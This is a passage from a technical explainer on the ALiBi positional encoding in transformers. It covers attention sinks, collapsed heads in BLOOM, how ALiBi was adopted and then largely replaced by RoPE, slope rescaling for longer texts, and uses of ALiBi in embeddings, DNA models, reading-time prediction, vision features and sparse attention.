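Training data had a separate effect. When every training example put the matching item either first or last, two-layer networks with sinusoidal vectors or RoPE became most accurate at both ends and least accurate in the middle. This U shape did not appear when the matching items were evenly spread or always in one place. Natural text may have a similar imbalance, since writers often put important information at the beginning and end, but Wu and colleagues leave this open. Rahimi and colleagues cite work from 2025 that attributes most of the U shape to the kinds of retrieval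 that training rewards.

With the causal mask alone, the networks learned to favour the first item but not the last. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that NoPE models imitate a positional encoding. The evidence is limited because these networks had only two layers of attention and lacked the feed-forward layers of a real decoder.

Architecture therefore gives a model a starting preference, which training can strengthen or largely overcome. The Qwen models in these tests use RoPE, so the results don't show how an ALiBi model of similar size and training would perform.

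### Attention sinks under ALiBi

Influence can build up at the first token even if no single head gives it much weight. But in many trained models, individual heads do put a large weight on it, which makes it an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 60 million parameters and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their weight on average in 64-token texts.

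| Encoding | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| NoPE | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| ALiBi | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 32.7% | 3.74 |
| Learned vectors | 33.1% | 3.79 |
| T5's bias | 35.5% | 5.45 |

The T5 model trained poorly, so its figure is hard to compare with the others. ALiBi had about as many sinks as NoPE, so its distance penalty didn't noticeably affect how many formed.

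Gu and colleagues trace sinks mainly to the softmax, which makes attention weights sum to 1. A head must therefore assign all its weight even when no token is relevant. The first token can take that weight with little effect on the output because its value vector is small, and its key points in a direction that matches most queries. When the researchers gave each head an extra learned key with a value of zero, the sinks moved to that key. Sinks almost disappeared when they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which lets the weights add up to any total, and the loss was slightly lower, at 3.70.

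They also proved that an ALiBi model has no sink on the first token if the text is one token repeated over and over:

1. ALiBi adds no position vectors, so all the tokens enter the first layer with the same vector and have the same query, key and value.
2. Each head's output is a weighted average of identical values. It equals that value whatever the weights are, so the penalty has no effect on it.
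3. The feed-forward network then transforms identical vectors in the same way. All tokens therefore leave the layer identical, and the argument repeats for every later layer.
4. Content scores are equal in every head, so only the penalty affects the weights. They are highest for the current token and lowest for the first.

A sink under ALiBi therefore requires the first token's vector to differ from the rest. With NoPE, the same input of repeated tokens produces no sink, because every head spreads its weight evenly over them. Multiplying these even weights through many layers still concentrates influence on the first token, so this concentration doesn't require a sink.

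### The collapsed heads in BLOOM

In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) found that 31% to 44% of the heads in four BLOOM models, with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, put most of their attention weight on the first token. Counting from zero, these were mainly heads 9 through 15 in the models with 16 heads per layer, and heads 20 or 21 through 30 in the models with 32.

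Schallon blames ALiBi's steepest penalties but cites head 15, whose slope of 0.0039 (1/256) is the gentlest in the schedule. Schallon's appendix lists a slope of 0.7071 for head 0. The appendix also treats the first token as having no penalty, although it has the largest penalty because it is the farthest away. This mistake may come from the shortcut BLOOM uses, which gives the first token a bias of zero and every later token a positive bonus.

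With the order corrected, the affected heads have slopes from about 1/32 to 1/256 in the 16-head models and about 1/38 to 1/215 in the larger ones. The boundary is at nearly the same slope in both sizes, so slope does seem to matter, but in the opposite direction from Schallon's explanation. The next table gives the content score the first token needs to hold half the weight from 100 places back if every later token has a content score of 0.

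| Head (of 16) | Slope | Penalty on first token | Content score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 70.7 | 71.4 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| 9 | 1/32 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 1/256 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Heads with steep slopes can't use a distant first token as a sink, because no realistic score would offset the penalty, but heads with gentle slopes easily can. ALiBi thus appears to limit which heads form sinks, while the softmax encourages sinks to form. BLOOM's share of heads with sinks is also low compared with that of RoPE models. Gu and colleagues found sinks in 92% of heads in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B, though they used a lower threshold and different texts.

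It is also unclear whether these heads need repair. In Schröder and colleagues' small ALiBi model, retrieval depended most on the heads with gentle slopes, and a head that attends mainly to the first token in one text may retrieve information in another. Schallon reports that the classification was stable across prompts, but this use would not show up in prompts without a distant fact to look up.

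The proposed repair resets the query, key and value matrices of the affected heads and retrains only those heads. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it raised the number of heads that Schallon counts as healthy from 242 to 379 out of 384. The effect on perplexity was mixed:

| Model | Text used for the repair | 12 separate prompts | Held-out web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.99 | 21.45 | 32.42 |
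| Repaired on a specialised collection | 15.10 | 28.76 | 74.11 |
| Repaired on web text | 20.80 | 29.59 | 29.30 |

The first column uses a different text for the model repaired on web text, so its 20.80 can't be compared with the figures above it. Each repaired model improved on held-out or training text of the kind used for its repair and got worse on the 12 separate prompts. Schallon attributes this to specialisation. Further training on the same text could produce these gains by itself, and Schallon reports no perplexity for a model trained that way without resetting the heads. The results show that retraining can move these heads' attention away from the first token, but not that this makes BLOOM a better language model.

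## Where ALiBi has been used and what replaced it

When Press and colleagues introduced ALiBi in 2021, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 used learned position vectors and GPT-J used RoPE. Over the next two years, developers of several large models chose ALiBi. Most of the field then settled on RoPE, although ALiBi is still used in other areas.

### BLOOM and the BigScience comparison

BigScience, an international research collaboration, had a budget of one million GPU hours for BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, and tested design choices on smaller models first. For *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), Le Scao, Wang and colleagues trained decoders with 1.3 billion parameters on 112 billion tokens of web text, changing only the positional encoding. Without giving the models any examples, they then measured average accuracy on 27 language tasks,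 where guessing would score 33.3%.

| Encoding | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| NoPE | 41.23% |
| RoPE | 41.46% |
| Learned vectors | 41.71% |
| ALiBi | 43.70% |

ALiBi's lead of 2 points was larger than the effect of any other architectural change tested. The comparison stayed within the training length of 2,048 tokens, so the lead did not come from handling longer texts. *BLOOM* (2022) gives smoother training as another reason for choosing ALiBi.

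The evidence is limited because the table includes no measure of variation between runs and Press co-wrote the paper. Press and colleagues had also found no perplexity advantage for ALiBi over sinusoidal vectors at the same model size.

### Other models that adopted it

MosaicML (2023) chose ALiBi for its MPT-7B model partly to handle long texts. It fine-tuned one version, StoryWriter, on fiction in sequences of 65,000 tokens and then used it to generate texts of up to 84,000 tokens, an ability MosaicML credits to ALiBi. This shows that the model can generate text about 1.3 times as long as its training sequences, but not that the end of a story depends on its beginning. On a test of finding one piece of information planted in a text, the base model, which was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, scored 0.51 out of 1 within that length and 0.09 beyond it.

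Schröder and colleagues' list of ALiBi models also includes Baichuan-13B, for Chinese and English, and the Jais family, for Arabic and English, with up to 30 billion parameters. Eight of the ten publications they cite for the listed models date from 2022 or 2023.

### Why RoPE became the usual choice

The Falcon project used ALiBi in its Falcon-RW models and RoPE in its main series. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) compared the two in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and found that RoPE had at most a limited advantage. The team still chose RoPE, in line with other popular models such as LLaMA, and wrote custom code to reduce the extra computation it requires.

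This disagrees with the BigScience result, where ALiBi led RoPE by 2.2 points. The two teams trained on different text and different amounts of it, and nobody has established which difference mattered. Schröder and colleagues suggest that RoPE became the default partly because it did better in later comparisons. They cite the FIRE experiments, in which ALiBi had the highest perplexity.

By 2023, ALiBi was also losing its main advantage, because researchers had found ways to extend RoPE models to longer texts with little further training. The best known is position interpolation, which Chen and colleagues proposed that year. To run a model trained on 2,048-token sequences on sequences twice as long, it halves every position number. The token at position 3,000 then gets the rotation for position 1,500, and no two tokens are farther apart than in training. But neighbouring tokens are only half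 a position apart, so the model has to distinguish smaller rotations than it learned to. Chen and colleagues extended LLaMA models to up to 32,768 tokens this way, with at most 1,000 steps of further training.

The survey *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* attributes the popularity of such methods to their good results and extremely low overhead, and notes that several open models already used them. A fixed scaling factor makes models worse on short texts, so later versions adjust the factor to the text's length.

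In August 2026, Schröder and colleagues described RoPE as the default. They knew of no use of KERPLE, FIRE or Sandwich outside research, possibly because each requires more computation than ALiBi.

Some recent designs, such as Kimi Linear and the hybrids with windowed RoPE layers, use no positional encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text, but their other layers still favour nearby tokens.

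### Rescaling ALiBi's slopes

ALiBi has its own version of position interpolation. Al-Khateeb, Dey and colleagues (2023), in *Position Interpolation Improves ALiBi Extrapolation*, make the slopes gentler when a text exceeds the training length $L$. For a text of $L'$ tokens, each head uses

$$m' = m\,\frac{L}{L'}$$

The method needs no further training and changes nothing for texts within the training length. If a model trained on texts of 8,192 tokens reads one of 16,384, its smallest slope is halved from 1/256 to 1/512. At that slope, the penalty on the farthest token is 32 instead of 64, which matches the largest penalty that head applied in training.

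Al-Khateeb and colleagues tested two models with a training length of 8,192 tokens, BTLM-3B and MPT-7B, on ten mathematical documents. Perplexity stayed low up to only 9,000 or 10,000 tokens with the original slopes, but up to at least 16,000 with rescaled slopes. For versions with a training length of 2,048 tokens, rescaling raised the limit from between 2,500 and 3,000 tokens to about 4,000.

BTLM-3B also summarised documents of up to 16,384 tokens. Each summary was scored on how many words and word pairs it shared with one written by a person.

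| Documents | Measure | Original slopes | Rescaled slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | Single words | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| | Word pairs | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Government reports | Single words | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| | Word pairs | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The scores roughly doubled, but from a very low starting point. The paper has no comparison with a model trained on texts of this length, so it is unclear how far rescaling reverses the loss.

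Rescaling also helped the model name the first topic of a long conversation, but accuracy at retrieving a number from a particular line still fell as documents grew. One likely reason is that halving a slope doubles the number of tokens that share a head's attention, which dilutes it. Rescaling also makes steep heads less precise about the order of neighbouring words.

### Encoders for documents and DNA

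An embedding model turns a text into one vector, so a search system can compare texts by comparing their vectors. *Jina Embeddings 2* (2023) describes a BERT variant that applies ALiBi in both directions and accepts 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as the leading open models of the time. The model was competitive on MTEB, a standard benchmark for embeddings. According to *TabEmbed* (2026), the next version, Jina Embeddings v3, accepts the same number of tokens but uses RoPE.

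In encoders that fill in hidden words, ALiBi starts to perform worse on sequences of 2,048 tokens as models get larger, according to ICLR Blogposts.

ALiBi has also been useful for DNA, where sequences are very long. *dnaGrinder* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) trained an ALiBi encoder on sequences of 12,000 base pairs (about 700 to 2,300 tokens). The encoder then identified species from sequences of 120,000 base pairs with 100% accuracy, compared with 64% for HyenaDNA, the only other model tested that could process such long inputs on one GPU.

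This shows that the encoder keeps working at ten times its training length. It is weaker evidence that the encoder combines distant information, because short patterns found throughout a genome might be enough to identify a species.

### Predicting how long people take to read a word

People tend to spend longer reading words that are hard to predict. Psycholinguists measure unpredictability as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives a word. Human memory fades, whereas a standard transformer has perfect access to thousands of earlier tokens, so Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers’ Fit to Reading Times*, tested whether ALiBi would make surprisal a better predictor of reading times.

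They trained very small models, with two layers and four heads per layer, on about 2.1 billion tokens. The reading times came from six English collections, some recorded by eye tracking and others by having people press a key to reveal each word. The researchers first used a statistical model to predict the times from simpler facts, such as each word's length and frequency. They then added surprisal to the model and measured how much the fit improved by the rise in the log-likelihood of the observed times.

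| Language model | Rise in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| RoPE | 2,149 |
| RoPE, with ALiBi added only after training | 2,088 |
| ALiBi in training, slope of 1/256 in every head | 2,129 |
| ALiBi in training, slope of 1 in every head | 2,288 |
| ALiBi in training, standard slopes | 2,553 |

Training with ALiBi improved the fit significantly, by 404 points over RoPE. Adding the penalty to a model already trained without it made the fit slightly worse, so the model has to be trained with it. Much of the gain comes from using different slopes across heads, since the best of seven slopes shared by every head, a slope of 1, gained only 139 points.

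Clark and colleagues suggest that different slopes help with different grammatical relations. Heads with steep slopes gave the most weight to links between a verb and its subject or object, which are usually close together. In the second layer, a head with a slope of 1/16 gave the most weight to links between a pronoun and the noun it refers to, which are often farther apart. Part of this pattern follows from the penalty, since steep heads favour nearby words whatever their grammatical role.

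The better fit doesn't prove that ALiBi resembles human memory, because the ALiBi model also had lower perplexity than the RoPE model. Among the other models in the study, those with lower perplexity generally fitted reading times better. About 250 points of the 404-point gain came from one collection, in which 14 people read an Agatha Christie novel, and almost none came from a collection of newspaper editorials.

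### Removing position from image features

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. The DINO models, which learn from images without labels, produce a list of numbers called features for each patch. Other software uses these features to divide an image into regions. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) found that some features rise steadily from one side of an image to the other, whatever the image shows. This is a problem for microscope images of materials, where the left and right sides often show the same thing.

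The test for this positional bias was to predict each patch's coordinates from its features. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 or below means the features are of no use. On microscope images, DINOv2, which uses learned position vectors, scored 0.86, and DINOv3, which uses RoPE, scored 0.97. Four models trained with labels or captions, one of which also uses RoPE, scored 0.21 or less, so the encoding is only part of the cause.

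Pawlowsky and colleagues then replaced the encodings with a two-dimensional version of ALiBi, which subtracts the straight-line distance between two patches from their attention score. They trained the altered models to reproduce the original features, except the four that depended most on position. The scores fell to −0.06 for DINOv2 and −0.31 for DINOv3, but only to 0.26 and 0.17 on photographs of textures, so some bias may remain there.

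A distance penalty can do this because it is the same for any two patches equally far apart, regardless of where they are in the image or which is on the left. The edges could still reveal position, since a corner patch has two direct neighbours and a central patch has four. The researchers therefore measured distance as if the left edge joined the right and the top joined the bottom, which gives every patch the same set of distances to the others. If all patches look alike, they start with identical vectors, which stay identical through every layer.

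RoPE also uses relative positions, but it distinguishes left from right and has no such joined edges. A model using it can therefore in principle detect that nothing lies to the left of a patch. In a test with a single attention layer and random input, models with learned vectors, sinusoidal vectors or RoPE could learn to output each patch's coordinates, but models with ALiBi or NoPE could not.

These models had only a very weak preference for near patches. Every head had a slope of 1, and the researchers divided each distance by the largest one in the image, so the penalty never exceeded 1. Even the farthest patch kept 37% of its unnormalised weight. The benefit therefore came mainly from removing absolute position. A DINOv2 version with no positional encoding did about as well on standard image segmentation tests.

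The penalty helped with enlarged images. The ALiBi version's features followed local colour and texture more than whole objects, but this problem was worse without any encoding. Dividing by the largest distance may contribute to the problem, because it weakens the penalty in larger images, much as slope rescaling does in longer texts. Leaving out the division reduced the problem but brought back some positional bias. *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026) also reports that position interpolation worsened results for all four attention-bias encodings in its vision tests.

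### Skipping pairs that hardly count

A fixed penalty also lets us predict which pairs of tokens will matter little before computing their scores. Wolfson and Wagner showed that random block patterns, in which tokens attend only within their own block, average out to ALiBi's decay factors. Their approximation theorem, presented at ICML 2026, gives the number of patterns needed for a given accuracy.

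In any one pattern, two tokens either share a block or do not, so the average over $s$ patterns behaves like the share of heads in $s$ coin tosses. For a text of $n$ tokens, the probability that any of the $n^2$ averages is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$2n^2 e^{-2s\varepsilon^2}$$

With 8,192 tokens, about 1,170 patterns are enough to keep every error below 0.1 with 99% probability, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the text's length $n$. With ten patterns and a slope of 1/256, the longest block has at most about 5,800 tokens with 99% probability, however long the text is. The computation therefore grows almost in proportion to $n$.

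The saving depends on the slope. At a slope of 1/256, blocks average 512 tokens, so $s$ patterns require fewer scores than ordinary attention only if the text is longer than about $512s$ tokens. That is 5,120 tokens for ten patterns and about 600,000 for 1,170. At a slope of 1/2, blocks average four tokens, so the text only has to be longer than a few tokens per pattern.

The guarantee for the head's output also requires that, for every query, the share of attention left after the penalty be larger than the sampling error. If a query's only good match is 1,000 tokens back, a penalty with a slope of 1/256 leaves that match about 2% of its weight, and a small error in the decay factor can change the output considerably. The approximation is therefore least reliable for queries that depend on distant text.

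Wolfson and Wagner tested the method in three language models. They trained two Qwen3 models from scratch, one on Wikipedia text and one on books, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on Wikipedia text. The table gives each model's perplexity.

| Model | Test length | Original design | ALiBi | Ten patterns | Fixed blocks of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8,000 (trained) | 20.21 | 18.92 | 19.07 | 19.79 |
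| | 16,000 | 21.32 | 18.75 | 19.04 | 19.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8,000 (trained) | 11.78 | 11.75 | 12.30 | 12.84 |
| | 64,000 | 12.63 | 11.40 | 12.22 | 13.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,000 (trained) | 6.35 | 6.50 | 6.70 | 7.35 |
| | 16,000 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 6.71 | 7.38 |

Ten patterns came close to exact ALiBi in the smallest model. They were less accurate in the other two models, but always better than fixed blocks. Far fewer patterns than the theorem requires can therefore give usable results.

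The ALiBi column also fits Press and colleagues' suggestion that a recency bias helps most when training data are scarce. At the training length, ALiBi lowered perplexity by 6% in the model trained on about 100 million words, made almost no difference in the one trained on 2 billion, and slightly worsened Mistral-7B, which had already been trained on far more text.

The method has not yet produced a measured speedup. Graphics processors handle one large table of scores efficiently, and splitting the work into many small blocks loses some of that efficiency. Wolfson and Wagner expect that any practical gain may require much longer texts than those they tested.
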